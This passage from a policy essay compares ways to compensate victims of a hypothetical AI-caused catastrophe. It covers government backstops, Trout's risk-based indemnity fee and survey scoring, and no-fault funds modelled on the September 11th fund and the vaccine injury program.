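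A backstop that charges developers could therefore distort their decisions less than an expectation of informal help that costs them nothing, since they would at least pay for the risk they create. TRIA has no such charge, so it is a poor model in this respect. The argument also depends on who gets the informal help. Relief for the families of the 300 dead would hardly affect how careful the developer was, because it would not save the developer from bankruptcy. A rescue of the developer itself, perhaps because hospitals could not run without its model, would weaken care much more, and a backstop law could forbid the use of backstop money for this.

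A formal promise might also be larger than the informal one. If Congress would otherwise have paid half of a $40 billion shortfall, promising to pay all of it would double what taxpayers expected to pay. They would be worse off unless developers' fees covered the increase.

### Trout's mandatory indemnity

Trout proposes charging developers for the risk in advance. Every developer that trained a model above a certain size would have to join a federal programme and pay a fee for each training run. In return, the government would promise to pay for disasters too large for private insurers. The programme would measure size by "effective compute", the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in the efficiency of algorithms.

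A government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do. In a regular survey, perhaps yearly, independent experts, insurers, officials and developers would estimate how likely each kind is. Developers know the most about their own models, but they have the most to gain from understating the danger.

To encourage honest answers, the government would pay respondents according to a scoring rule called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted.

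Suppose the survey asks whether the yearly chance of a certain disaster is above 0.1%. Everyone predicts that 15% of respondents will say yes, but 30% do. The score is the natural logarithm of the actual share divided by the predicted share:

- Yes: ln(30% ÷ 15%) = 0.69
- No: ln(70% ÷ 85%) = −0.19

Respondents also earn points for predicting accurately. The rule rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who believes the risk is high will expect more people to share her view than the sceptics expect. She therefore expects "yes" to be surprisingly common, so she expects to score best by answering honestly. This works only if she believes most other respondents are answering honestly too.

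A developer also has an incentive to understate the risk. If the fee is $100 million and depends on the average of 100 estimates, a developer that answers zero instead of 0.1% saves $1 million, so the reward for honesty would have to exceed that. Trout proposes an alternative, which is to leave out a developer's own answer when setting its fee. He notes that each developer could then raise its rivals' fees by refusing to understate the risk when the others do. But it could raise them further by exaggerating the risk, so the programme would still need a large majority of independent respondents.

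Trout also proposes heavy fines for collusion and rewards for whistleblowers. He acknowledges that the scoring rule needs more testing. Even if it works perfectly, it reveals only what experts believe, and they could all be wrong.

### Where the fees would go

Trout would spend the fees on AI programmes in the public interest, including safety research that developers help to choose. The government would add to the developers' contributions under a formula called quadratic financing, which sets a project's total funding by adding the square roots of the contributions and squaring the sum. If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, it would receive $16 million, of which $12 million would be public money. If one developer gave the whole $4 million, the project would get no public money. The formula favours research that several companies consider useful, but a company could exploit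 it by pretending to be several contributors.

Fees spent on research would not be available for victims. Even if the government saved every fee, $100 million a year for 20 years would come to $2 billion before interest, or 2% of a $100 billion loss. The Treasury would have to borrow the rest. Trout's programme is therefore mainly a tax on risk, combined with a government promise to compensate victims. The tax could still discourage the risk-taking that might lead to a catastrophe too large for any government to compensate.

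### One fee, and a tenfold error

Suppose a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss that the public would bear. A fee equal to the expected loss would be:

0.1% × $100 billion = $100 million a year

If the developer trained two similar models a year, it might pay $50 million for each. The table shows what happens if the government charges $100 million but the true probability is ten times higher or lower.

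| True yearly probability | Correct fee | Error in a $100 million fee | Public benefit of halving the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $10 million | $90 million too high | $5 million a year |
| 0.1% | $100 million | None | $50 million a year |
| 1% | $1 billion | $900 million too low | $500 million a year |

If halving the risk also halved the fee, the developer would save $50 million a year in every row. If the true probability were 1%, it would not spend $200 million a year on a precaution worth $500 million to the public. If the true probability were 0.01%, it would spend $40 million to prevent $5 million of expected harm. Estimates of nuclear risk differ by more than a factor of ten after decades of experience with reactors, so errors of this size are quite possible for AI. If the government suspected that its estimate was far too low, requiring the precaution before release would be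 safer than relying on the fee.

The fee might not reward precautions. Trout criticises the old federal fees for nuclear indemnity because they depended on a reactor's maximum power, which gave owners no reason to run it more safely. But he recommends basing his own fee on effective compute and gives no formula. If two developers used the same amount of compute, the careful one would pay as much as the careless one unless the survey also judged their safeguards. Better research could lower everyone's fees after the next survey, but a developer that paid for it would get only part of the benefit.

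### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Researchers could use TRIA's history to test whether free reinsurance makes insurers careless. The deductible rose from 7% of premiums in 2003 to 20% in 2007, and the federal share later fell from 85% to 80%, while insurers' duty to offer coverage remained. If insurers spread their terrorism risks more widely as they became responsible for more of the losses, free reinsurance was probably part of the problem. If they didn't, the duty to offer coverage would be a more likely explanation. Researchers would have to allow for other changes in the market over those years.

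Evidence about how carefully insured parties act would be more useful for AI. If Congress introduced a backstop for some AI uses before others, researchers could compare how much developers spent on testing, how quickly they fixed known faults and how many hospitals kept working backups. A decline in those measures only where the backstop applied would support its opponents, while no decline, or an improvement where developers paid risk-based fees, would support Trout.

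The survey could also be tested on smaller accidents. Experts could estimate the chance of AI failures costing $10 million or more, which may happen often enough to check the estimates within a few years. If events they gave a 10% chance happened about a tenth of the time, their estimates for larger accidents would deserve somewhat more trust.

A decade without a catastrophe would be very weak evidence about the correct fee. If the yearly probability of a catastrophe is 0.1%, the chance of getting through a decade without one is about 99%. If the yearly probability is 1%, that chance is still about 90%, even though the correct fee would be ten times as high.

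## The case for compensating victims without proof of fault

A federal backstop pays only people with a valid legal claim, so victims may have to win a lawsuit before they receive any money from it. A no-fault compensation fund would pay anyone who showed eligible harm, without requiring proof that someone had been careless. Haykel, an analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls this option the "net", in contrast to the "stick" of tort liability and the "carrot" of legal immunity for developers that accept audits.

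He argues that lawsuits over AI agents may be slow and often fail, because several companies contribute to each agent, outsiders can't see how it was designed, and even good safeguards sometimes fail. A fund would check only that the harm happened and fell into a category it covered. The Future of Life Institute makes a similar argument for its strict liability bill, but under that bill a victim would still have to sue a company and collect from it. A fund can pay the victim even if the company is bankrupt.

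### Proposals for AI

Haykel would start with pilot schemes in narrow areas. One pilot might repay people whose AI financial agent spent more than a minimum amount without permission. He expects a general fund to have the same problems as private AI insurance: scarce data, moral hazard and, if joining is voluntary, adverse selection.

Tran (2025), in *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI*, proposes a state-backed fund for harm from regulatory sandboxes, programmes that let companies test new products under official supervision while temporarily exempt from some rules. Tran argues that a government that designs and supervises an experiment shares responsibility for the risk, and that the exemptions may take away legal claims victims would otherwise have. This is a good reason to use public money for harm from a sandbox, but a weaker one for harm from a model that a company released without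 seeking approval, like the agent in the invented accident.

Older plans either went further or covered only one product. In 2019 Jin Yoshikawa proposed social insurance that would replace most lawsuits over personal injuries from AI. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) describes the legal scholar Tracy Pearl's plan for victims of self-driving cars. Buyers and sellers would pay a tax on each car, and the federal road safety agency would use the money to compensate deaths and injuries in full. People who preferred to sue could still do so.

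These plans leave open many details of a fund for a national disaster. Congress has had to work out such details twice, for the victims of September 11th and for children injured by vaccines.

### The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund

The law that created the fund was mainly a rescue of the airlines. President George W. Bush signed it 11 days after the attacks, on 22 September 2001. It capped what victims could recover from an airline, including punitive damages, at the limit of the airline's liability insurance. It also sent all the suits to one federal court in New York.

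Families could instead apply to the fund, but as FindLaw explained, they gave up the right to sue when they submitted a claim, before the amount was decided. The law covered people who had died or suffered physical harm at the crash sites, but not people whose only injury was emotional or businesses that had lost customers.

The attorney general appointed Kenneth Feinberg, who later ran BP's claims office, as special master. The law forbade him to consider who was liable, according to *Final Report of the Special Master* by Feinberg, Biros and colleagues. He had 120 days to decide each claim and 20 more to authorise payment, and no court could review his decision. Congress did not cap individual awards or the total.

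For a death, his office calculated the award in three steps:

- It estimated the victim's lost earnings and benefits from age, income and family size. The standard calculation ignored income above roughly the top 2% of earners, though a family could ask for more at a hearing.
- It added $250,000 for the victim's suffering, and $100,000 for a spouse and for each dependent.
- It subtracted life insurance, pensions and similar payments, but not charity.

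Suppose a man with a wife and two children would have earned another $1.5 million. Adding $250,000 for him and $300,000 for his family gives $2.05 million. If his life insurance paid $400,000, his family would get $1.65 million from the fund.

The fund opened 14 weeks after the attacks and finished in June 2004. It paid $7.049 billion to the families of 2,880 people who died and to 2,680 people who were injured, an average of over $2 million per death and nearly $400,000 per injury. Feinberg's *Closing Statement from the Special Master* reports more than 7,300 claims, so about a quarter ended without a payment.

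Feinberg and colleagues call the fund "an unqualified success" because 97% of the bereaved families joined it. They credit its speed, the informal hearings, and staff who told families what they were likely to get before they committed. These surely helped, but the same law also made lawsuits less attractive by capping the airlines' liability, so the 97% doesn't show how families would choose between a fund and an uncapped suit.

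Fewer than 100 families sued instead. By 2009 more than 90 of them had settled for a total of about $500 million, or over $5 million each on average. Comparing this with the fund's $2 million exaggerates what the other families gave up, because many of those who sued had lost high earners and the fund had subtracted insurance from its awards. The last family settled in September 2011, ten years after the attacks.

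Awards ranged from a guaranteed $250,000 to more than $8 million, according to JURIST's *9/11 victim compensation report released; shows success, inequities* (2004). The differences upset some families, especially those of emergency responders, as the Los Angeles Times' *Sept. 11 Victims Fund Is Declared an Overall Success* reported. Feinberg came to think that Congress should have paid everyone the same. Sebok (2004), in *The Post-September 11 Compensation of Different Victim Groups*, replied that equal awards would probably have made the fund much less successful. He is probably right if success means keeping people out of court, because a banker's widow offered the same as everyone else would have had the most to gain from suing.

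### The illnesses that came later

Many people who had worked or lived near the ruins of the World Trade Center fell ill years after the fund closed. President Obama signed a law reopening it in January 2011, and the Federal Register's *James Zadroga 9/11 Health and Compensation Act of 2010* (2011) sets out the rules for doing so. By the end of 2025, the reopened fund had received 105,975 claims and awarded $16.88 billion, according to the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund's *VCF Program Statistics* (2026). Those awards total more than twice what the original fund paid.

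The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) says that the fund still receives about 900 new claims a month, up from 700 the year before, and that deaths from related illnesses now far outnumber deaths on the day of the attacks. Claimants find it harder each year to prove that they were present, so the fund has asked employers such as the Secret Service and the New York City jails for their records.

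Congress at first gave the reopened fund a fixed sum. In February 2019, with the money running out, the special master cut awards by 50% for people who had already applied and by 70% for later applicants. Congress restored the full amounts that July. It also extended the claims deadline from December 2020 to October 2090 and promised whatever money the claims required, as the IBM Center for The Business of Government notes.

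A hospital shutdown could cause the same problem on a smaller scale. If it delayed cancer scans, some patients would learn only years later that the delay had taken away their chance of recovery. A fund that closed after 33 months would exclude them, and a fixed sum might run out before they applied.

### The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program

In the early 1980s, parents sued the makers of the whooping cough vaccine over seizures and brain damage, and two of the three American manufacturers stopped making it. Congress passed a law in 1986 to keep vaccines on the market and compensate injured children. The resulting program has paid more than $4 billion since it opened in 1988, according to Haykel.

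A tax on vaccines pays for the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. The rate is 75 cents a dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so a combined shot for measles, mumps and rubella carries a tax of $2.25.

A person injured by a vaccine files a claim against the federal health secretary, not the manufacturer. One of up to eight special masters at a federal court in Washington decides the claim, starting with the Vaccine Injury Table, which lists injuries for each vaccine and the period in which they must begin. For example, the table lists a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a measles shot. If the injury matches the table, the special master presumes that the vaccine caused it, and the government can defeat the claim only by proving another cause.

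If the injury is not listed in the table, the claimant has to prove causation. Under *Althen v. Secretary of Health and Human Services* (2005), she needs a medical theory of how the vaccine could cause her injury, a logical sequence of events showing that it did, and a plausible interval between the vaccination and the injury. The health department can change the table by regulation. In 1995 it removed a seizure disorder that many families had relied on in their claims, and for the next two decades most claimants had to prove causation themselves.

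The program pays medical costs and lost earnings without a cap, up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, and $250,000 for a death. Congress has never raised the $250,000 figures, and inflation since 1986 has cut their value by about two-thirds. The program also pays the lawyers' fees, even for many claims that fail.

Claimants must go through the vaccine program before they can sue a manufacturer. They see the result before deciding whether to reject it and go to court, whereas families that joined the September 11th fund gave up their right to sue before they knew their award. But claimants who reject the result have few claims left to bring, because the Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that the 1986 law bars claims that a vaccine's design was unsafe.

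Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, studied the program because reformers wanted similar specialised tribunals for medical malpractice. In *A Dose of Reality for Specialized Courts* (2015), she concluded that it had not delivered the quick and simple compensation Congress promised. Claimants no longer had to prove carelessness, but the two sides still hired experts and fought over whether the vaccine had caused the injury. Federal auditors found in 2014 that claims filed since 1999 took an average of five and a half years. That average includes more than 5,000 claims that vaccines had caused autism, most of which waited years for test cases that the families lost. An ordinary claim was probably faster, but it still took far longer than the 240 days the law intended.

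Engstrom does credit the law with saving the vaccine industry. She writes, in a passage Ramakrishnan quotes, that shielding manufacturers "revitalized the vaccine marketplace" and that research flourished. AI developers have not been leaving the market for fear of lawsuits, so Congress has less reason to shield them too.

### Proving that AI caused the death

An AI fund could have the same trouble with causation. American hospitals record roughly 14,000 deaths in an ordinary week. If the agent in the hypothetical accident failed at a tenth of those hospitals, the 300 deaths the shutdown caused would come on top of about 1,400 that would have happened that week anyway.

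If the fund paid $10 million for every death at an affected hospital, it would spend $17 billion instead of $3 billion, mostly on families the agent had not harmed. If it made every family prove that the patient would otherwise have lived, it would repeat the vaccine program's disputes between experts. The fund could reduce both problems by using a table of cases in which it presumes causation, for example when a patient died within 30 days of an operation that the shutdown had cancelled, or after missing a dose of an essential drug. Other families could bring their own evidence. Some errors would remain. The reopened September 11th fund, for instance, covers prostate cancer, which many of the men would have developed anyway.

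It should be easier to prove that AI was involved at all, provided the law requires developers to hand over records showing which hospitals ran the agent. A fund also has an advantage over a court when a criminal uses a downloaded model that nobody can identify, because victims would have to prove only that an AI model was used, not whose it was. Even that could be hard to prove if the attacker wrote part of the code himself.

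### Which of the $60 billion a fund would pay

A fund can pay for losses that victims can't recover under tort law, but only if Congress covers those losses in the statute. The table shows how different rules would apply to the hypothetical accident, assuming that the fund has enough money and identifies the right families.

| What the statute covers | Fund pays | Left uncompensated |
|---|---|---|
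| $250,000 a death, as in the vaccine program | $75 million | $59.9 billion |
| $2 million a death, about the September 11th average | $600 million | $59.4 billion |
| Deaths and property damage in full | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| The same, plus half of the lost income | $35 billion | $25 billion |
| All losses | $60 billion | $0 |

The first two rows are close copies of schemes that Congress has passed, and they would leave victims much worse off than a successful lawsuit against a solvent developer. The September 11th fund paid nothing to a restaurant near the World Trade Center that had lost its customers. By RAND's count, businesses in New York received about $23 billion after the attacks, mostly from their own insurers. In the invented accident, many of the shops and drivers would have no such insurance.

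Paying them would mean handling perhaps millions of claims, so the fund would need a formula. It could compare a shop's takings during the shutdown with those from the same week a year earlier. A shop whose takings fell from $20,000 to $5,000, but which made up $5,000 the following week and saved $4,000 on stock, would have lost $6,000. Tax records could confirm most of these figures. Excluding the first few days would leave out the smallest losses, but also about half of total losses.

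### Whether victims keep the right to sue

The more a fund pays, the easier it is to justify taking away the right to sue. A family would lose little by waiving its claim against the developer if the fund offered it $10 million soon after the accident. If the offer were $250,000, the family might give up almost all of the claim's value, and the developer would gain near-immunity for little money.

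Congress could let victims take the money and still sue for the rest, with a deduction so that nobody collected twice. Haykel points to no-fault car insurance, which operates in 12 states. It pays drivers for minor injuries regardless of who caused the crash, and lets them sue over serious ones. This threshold for lawsuits might work badly for an AI disaster, because the 300 deaths would all be serious enough to go to court. He also suggests requiring developers to join a fund and accept outside audits in return for immunity. This would protect victims better than a safe harbour alone.

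His other model is the federal oil spill fund, which can pay victims when the company responsible won't, then seek repayment from the company. This seems to suit AI better than a waiver. A similar fund would pay the families without a trial, and the government, which can afford a long lawsuit, would sue the developer. If the developer had only $20 billion, the government, not the victims, would bear the shortfall.

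But the government would need some rule of liability to recover the money from the developer. If it could recover only from a careless developer, its lawyers would have to prove the carelessness that victims no longer had to prove. If the developer owed the money whether or not it was careless, the system would be strict liability with faster payment to victims.

### Why only injuries from AI?

Ramakrishnan sees a case for a government compensation scheme, especially if AI causes widespread unemployment and greater inequality. But he finds it "by no means obvious" that such a scheme should cover only injuries caused by AI.

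Suppose two patients die because their hospitals' computers are down. An AI agent disabled the computers at one hospital, and an ordinary faulty update, like CrowdStrike's in 2024, disabled those at the other. Under an AI fund, the first family might get $10 million, while the second would have to sue. The second family has lost just as much, so it is hard to justify treating them worse.

New Zealand avoids the problem by compensating almost every kind of accidental injury, whatever the cause. Its scheme, in place since 1974, also bars most lawsuits over those injuries. An American version would be so radical a change that Ramakrishnan thinks a legislature should consider it only as part of wider economic reforms. It would also do little to cover most of the losses in the invented accident, because New Zealand's scheme compensates injured people, not shops that miss deliveries.

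Supporters of an AI fund can reply that the source of the money justifies the boundary. Like Trout's proposed fee, a levy based on the harm each developer's models do would give the developer a reason to make them safer. A general fund financed by income tax would compensate both families but give the developer no such reason. That incentive explains why a legislature might start with one industry, as Congress did with vaccines, although it doesn't make the unequal treatment fair to the second family.

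The reply works only if the levy follows risk, and the vaccine tax does not. It came closer when Congress charged $4.56 for a dose of the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine and 29 cents for a dose of polio vaccine. In 1997 Congress replaced those rates with a flat 75 cents a dose for each disease a vaccine prevents. A manufacturer whose vaccine causes twice as many injuries now pays no more tax than its rivals. Congress could easily make the same choice for AI, because a flat percentage of revenue is much simpler to collect than a charge based on risk.

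### A levy for losses too small to sue over

Diffuse harm is a hard case for the levy. If an AI adviser costs ten million households $200 each, no single household can tell bad advice from bad luck in the market. A public agency might distinguish them for the whole group by comparing households that use the adviser with similar ones that don't.

Suppose luck typically raises or lowers a household's result by $10,000. If each household's luck is independent, the difference between the averages of two groups of a million will typically be off by only about $14, so a $200 loss would stand out clearly. The agency would have to make sure the two groups were alike, since people who choose an AI adviser may take more risks anyway. If it managed that, it could charge the developer the full $2 billion without knowing which households had lost the money.

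The way developers are charged affects whether they prevent harm. If every developer paid in proportion to revenue, and the adviser's developer had 30% of the industry's revenue, it would pay $600 million of the $2 billion. It would then not spend $1 billion on a correction that would have saved households $2 billion. It would make the correction if it had to pay the full $2 billion.

Getting the money to the right households is harder. Examining all ten million claims at $50 each would cost $500 million, a quarter of the loss. Sending every user $200 automatically would be far cheaper, but a household that had lost $5,000 would get the same as one the adviser had helped. That is probably acceptable when the average loss is this small. Congress would be using the fund mainly to make the developer pay, and rough compensation would be a useful extra.

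Tran argues that company-level liability cannot deal with systemic harms spread across society. Some of these harms would be difficult for a fund to handle too. If fake videos reduce everyone's trust in genuine ones, there is no unaffected group to compare with and no way to calculate how much to charge developers. The government could still tax them, but the rate would be a political choice rather than a measure of the damage.

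The same is true of the AI taxes under discussion in Congress, which are meant to benefit workers or the public. Fortune (2026) reports that Senator Ron Wyden wants an excise tax with some of the revenue going to displaced workers, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren would tax AI companies partly on the energy their data centres use. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, with a portion of the companies' shares going to Americans. The rate would be 50% regardless of how safe a company's models were.
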